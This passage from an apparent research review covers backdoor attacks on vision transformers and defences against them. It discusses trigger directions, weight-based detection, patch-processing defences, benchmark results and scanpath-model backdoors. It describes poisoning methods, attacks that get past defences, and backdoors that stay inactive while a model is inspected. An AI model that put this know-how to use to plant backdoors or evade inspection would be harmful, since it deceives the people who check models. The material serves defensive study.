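The attacker also needs access to the teacher, or a good copy of it, to compute the perturbations and check the teacher's answers. The experiments used only one pair of classes per dataset, so it is unclear how much the attack's success depends on the choice of classes. Ma and colleagues trained new students from scratch, which leaves open whether a few such images in NAD's supposedly clean set would preserve an existing backdoor. They suggest two defences but did not test them. One is to reject images for which the teacher's prediction changes after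 a small transformation. The other is to search the teacher's features for groups of similar images that it assigns to an unrelated class.

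## Backdoors and defences in vision transformers

Researchers developed fine-pruning, NAD and most other repairs on convolutional networks, which process pictures differently from vision transformers (ViTs). ViT-B/16, a common ViT, cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 and turns each patch into a token, a list of 768 numbers. It adds a class token, which belongs to no patch and collects information about the whole picture. In each of the model's 12 blocks, an attention step computes how relevant each token is to every other and passes information between them accordingly. A second step then processes each token separately. Each step adds its results to the token's existing numbers. After the last block, the classifier uses only the class token.

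Fine-pruning and ANP remove the neurons that implement a backdoor, so they need the backdoor to be in particular neurons. In a transformer, a feature is often a direction, a fixed mixture of many of the 768 numbers, so removing any one number may barely affect it. Methods such as CLP, which measure the channels of convolutional layers, don't apply directly to transformers either. Attacks transfer more easily, and the Pre-trained Trojan worked on two transformer backbones.

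### Finding and removing the trigger's direction

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, tested whether a single direction controls a backdoor. They used ViT-B/16 models from BackdoorBench's public collection, which other researchers had trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. They ran $n$ pictures through each model with and without the trigger, and averaged the difference at each layer $l$:

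$$r^l = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\big(x_t^l - x^l\big)$$

Here $x^l$ is the layer's activity for a clean picture and $x_t^l$ is its activity for the same picture with the trigger. Much of each picture's content cancels out, leaving the trigger's typical effect. They computed one version for the class token and one for all tokens together.

If the direction controls the backdoor, adding it to the activity for a clean picture should produce the target class, and subtracting it for a triggered picture should restore the correct one. Karayalçin and colleagues also removed it from the model. With $\hat r$ scaled to length 1, they replaced each weight matrix $W$ that writes to the tokens with

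$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat r\,\hat r^{T} W$$

Suppose each token had only two numbers, the trigger's direction was $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$, and a block was about to add (5, 5) to a token. The component of (5, 5) along $\hat r$ has length $0.6\times5+0.8\times5 = 7$. Subtracting $7\hat r$ leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along $\hat r$.

The table gives averages for the 33 models in which the attack originally succeeded at least 90% of the time. The columns on adding and subtracting use the version for all tokens.

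| Result (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success before any change | 97.6 | 96.9 | 99.0 |
| Clean pictures sent to the target class by adding the direction | 96.5 | 87.5 | 99.5 |
| Triggered pictures classified correctly after subtracting it | 70.6 | 39.5 | 51.9 |
| Attack success after removing it from the weights | 0.3 | 15.9 | 1.3 |
| Triggered pictures classified correctly after removal | 84.6 | 51.4 | 56.4 |
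| Clean accuracy before removal | 95.4 | 78.6 | 70.7 |
| Clean accuracy after removal | 93.9 | 78.0 | 70.4 |

Removal from the weights is the strongest evidence, because it nearly eliminates most backdoors with little loss of clean accuracy. The exception is Blended on CIFAR-100, where one model's attack success rate fell only from 99.5% to 53.9%. The rate fell below 5% for all other attacks.

The high success rates from adding the direction are less surprising, because in the earliest layers, adding the average effect of a fixed trigger to all tokens is almost the same as putting the trigger in the picture. Using the class token alone is a harder test, where the results averaged 67.6% for adding and 21.3% for subtracting. Karayalçin and colleagues didn't tune the strength of these changes, so a better setting might improve both.

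They do not present the removal as a defence, because finding the direction requires the trigger. A defender could try a reconstructed trigger instead, but the real trigger might still work after the repair, as happened when Neural Cleanse guided the pruning of a TrojanNN model.

### Fixed patches and faint triggers

The layer at which the class token begins to carry the trigger depends on the attack. BadNets, TrojanNN and Blended use fixed patterns, so the model has to recognise different pieces of the trigger in different patches. WaNet, SSBA and BPP (which reduces the number of colour levels) make small changes that the model can detect in each patch separately. In these three attacks, the trigger's direction reaches the class token in earlier layers.

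For SSBA, the class token's effect starts to rise around the fifth or sixth layer on all three datasets. Karayalçin and colleagues also fine-tuned two other transformers, DeiT-S and Swin-S, on Tiny-ImageNet with 10% poisoning. Changing the class token affected the BadNets backdoor only in the last few layers, but affected WaNet from around the middle layers. Swin-S has no class token, so they used the average of all its tokens instead.

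The difference matters for defences that use adversarial perturbations. Earlier studies of convolutional networks found that such perturbations tend to push clean images towards a backdoor's target class. In the CIFAR-100 transformers, this happened to about 29% to 41% of images with BPP, but to at most 4.1% with WaNet and to 0.2% with Blended. An even spread over 100 classes would give 1%. The tendency was stronger on CIFAR-10, so a defence tested only on ten classes could look more general than it is.

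Karayalçin and colleagues then compared the perturbations with the trigger's direction. In a middle layer of the WaNet model with 5% poisoning, perturbations that led to the target class had an average cosine similarity of 0.68 with the trigger's direction, against −0.12 for the others. For BadNets, the two values were 0.03 and 0.04. The successful perturbations therefore seem to activate the backdoor in WaNet but to reach the target class some other way in BadNets. The WaNet result comes from just 60 images, but BPP showed the same pattern with many more.

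### Detection from weights, attention and patches

Because faint triggers affect early layers, Karayalçin and colleagues looked for signs of them in the weights. The final classifier has a direction $c_i$ for each class $i$. Their method counts how often the early layers write strongly along it:

$$s_i = \sum_{l\le n}\sum_j \mathbf{1}\big[\,|c_i^{T}W_l|_j > t\,\big]$$

The sum counts the entries above the threshold $t$ in the first $n$ layers. The method flags the top class if its score exceeds the second-highest by more than three standard deviations of the remaining scores. If the top score is 40, the second-highest is 6 and the standard deviation of the rest is 2, the gap is $(40-6)/2 = 17$ standard deviations, so the method flags the class.

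The method takes about a minute per model and needs no images. It detected WaNet and BPP easily, gave borderline results for SSBA and failed on patch triggers such as TrojanNN. A defender also has to choose $n$ and $t$ without knowing the attack. All the tested models had backdoors, so it is unknown how often the method would flag a clean one. An attacker who controls training could probably evade detection.

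Patch triggers are easier to find from the model's attention. In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) found that methods for showing which parts of a picture influenced a prediction highlight the trigger in transformers but not in convolutional networks. Covering the highlighted area at test time greatly reduced the attack success rate. In *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor*, Subramanya (2024) reports that developers can also apply the blocking during training. Such a method has no single area to cover when the trigger is spread across the picture.

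Another defence drops or shuffles some of an image's patches before the model adds information about their positions. In transformers, this affects clean and triggered images differently. According to *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (2022), the method detected more than 90% of BadNets images in transformers and wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of clean ones. In convolutional networks, it detected over 88% of BadNets images but wrongly flagged more than 10% of clean ones.

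Newer attacks are harder to stop this way. *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports that its attack still succeeded 72% to 91% of the time after patch processing on six datasets, while the success rates of older attacks mostly fell below 60%. This is probably because the defence can alter only a limited share of patches before clean accuracy suffers. In tests by Liu and colleagues, PASTA, which works from any patch, also got past defences designed for transformers. *Capacity Overflow* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) and *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describe backdoors that stay inactive while someone inspects the model.

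### Whether existing defences work worse on transformers

Karayalçin and colleagues, citing the BackdoorBench benchmark by Wu and colleagues, write that defences which work well on convolutional models lose much of their effect on vision transformers. The 2025 review by Abad and colleagues offers a further test, with more than 3,000 experiments on ViT-B/16 and three convolutional networks. It is not fully independent, since Krček and Picek worked on both this review and the paper by Karayalçin and colleagues.

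The results on smaller datasets mostly support the claim. On MNIST, many defences that preserved the accuracy of the convolutional networks considerably lowered the transformer's. On CIFAR-100, many defences gave their weakest results on the transformer. For example, Trap and Replace (a different method from the TR defence of Zhu and colleagues) left an attack success rate of about 7% on DenseNet-121 and 51% on ViT-B/16.

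On the full ImageNet, however, nearly every defence failed on all four architectures, either by leaving the backdoor in place or by ruining clean accuracy. The exception was Metasift, which kept the attack success rate at or below 1% and accuracy between roughly 66% and 80%, with the most usable result on the transformer. Metasift selects clean images before training, which may make the architecture less important.

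Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the default settings in its published code, without retuning it for the transformer. They say this probably underestimates several of the defences. Metasift's average clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only about 12%, which shows how poorly one set of settings can transfer. Defaults chosen for convolutional networks put a transformer at a particular disadvantage. The benchmark therefore supports the claim that many defences, as published, do worse on transformers, but it doesn't show how well they would do after proper adaptation.

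Zhu and colleagues adapted their defence, TR, to transformers by replacing its convolutional side branch with one made of six transformer blocks. They planted the backdoor by fine-tuning clean pre-trained models, and they observe that this separates ordinary knowledge from the backdoor from the start. That should make the test easier for TR, which depends on keeping the two apart.

Their experiments also show that transformers can be hard to attack when little of the training data is poisoned. BadNets failed on the two smaller models, ViT-T/16 and ViT-S/16, at a poisoning rate of 1%, so Zhu and colleagues raised the rate to 10%. At 1%, attacks on some of BackdoorBench's transformers succeeded only 40% to 70% of the time. But Subramanya found ViT the least robust of the architectures he compared, so a transformer's robustness seems to depend on the attack and on how the victim trains the model.

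### Predicting where people look

*Follow My Eyes* (Romero, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested repairs on a transformer with a different task, predicting scanpaths. Given a picture and a request such as "find the fork", a scanpath model predicts which points a person would look at, in what order and for how long. Virtual-reality systems can use these predictions to draw the most detail where the viewer will look. The main experiments used the GazeFormer model and COCO-Search18, a dataset with 21,622 training examples.

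The first attack, spatial misdirection, makes the model search for a knife instead of the requested object. The second, duration inflation, keeps the search directed at the requested object but adds two extra points along the way, so that it takes longer. The trigger is a white square covering 0.9% of the picture, an invisible character in the request, or both. The false scanpaths vary with the scene, so there is no single repeated path that would reveal the attack.

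For misdirection, utility is the share of clean searches that end on the requested object, and the attack success rate is the percentage by which the trigger lowers that share. For duration, utility measures how closely the predicted scanpath matches a human one, including its timing. An attack succeeds if the trigger lengthens the search by more than 11.5 milliseconds, which happened 5.5% of the time with a clean model.

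Romero and colleagues gave each defence 1,081 clean examples. The contrastive method retrains the model to distinguish correct scanpaths from random ones. The ranges below cover the three triggers at 10% poisoning.

| Defence | Misdirection, utility | Misdirection, attack success (%) | Duration, utility | Duration, attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.810–0.835 | 55.4–61.1 | 0.436–0.441 | 87.1–95.1 |
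| Fine-tuning | 0.729–0.776 | 47.2–55.6 | 0.427–0.433 | 70.1–91.8 |
| Fine-pruning | 0.673–0.691 | 0.4–17.2 | 0.197–0.269 | 0.7–8.0 |
| Contrastive | 0.729–0.747 | 40.2–49.3 | 0.377–0.384 | 66.2–94.4 |
| NAD | 0.770–0.812 | 40.9–50.1 | 0.439–0.445 | 22.4–82.4 |

Fine-pruning removed most of the backdoor's effect but reduced the model's utility more than any other defence. In the duration test, utility fell far below 0.403, the score of the next-best scanpath model, which Romero and colleagues treat as the minimum for a usable model. They set no minimum for misdirection, where a clean model scores 0.866. The defences that preserved utility left attack success rates above 40%, except for NAD against the white square in the duration test, which cut the rate from 87.1% to 22.4% with no loss of utility.

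A fifth defence, SecureGaze, tries to reconstruct a trigger that makes the model's outputs nearly identical. It detected neither attack, probably because the false scanpaths differ from scene to scene and the trigger may be in the picture, the text or both.

Unlike Abad and colleagues, Romero and colleagues tuned the defences for the model, for example by pruning 40% of neurons. But they chose the settings using a simpler backdoor that always produced the same path. They also pruned only the transformer and projection layers, because GazeFormer's visual backbone stays frozen. They had no convolutional model for comparison, so the failures could come from the text triggers or the unusual output as much as from the transformer.

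The misdirection score also counts any missed object as a success, wherever the search ends. When the requested object was the knife, the white square still lowered the share of successful searches from 64.3% to 53.6%, although perfect redirection to the knife would not have lowered it. Part of the measured effect therefore comes from disrupting the search rather than redirecting it.

Fine-pruning and NAD gave similar results on AiR-D, a dataset of people's eye movements recorded while they answered questions about pictures. NAD reduced the success rate of the duration inflation attack with a text trigger from 83% to 49%. Fine-pruning reduced it to 27% but lowered utility more.
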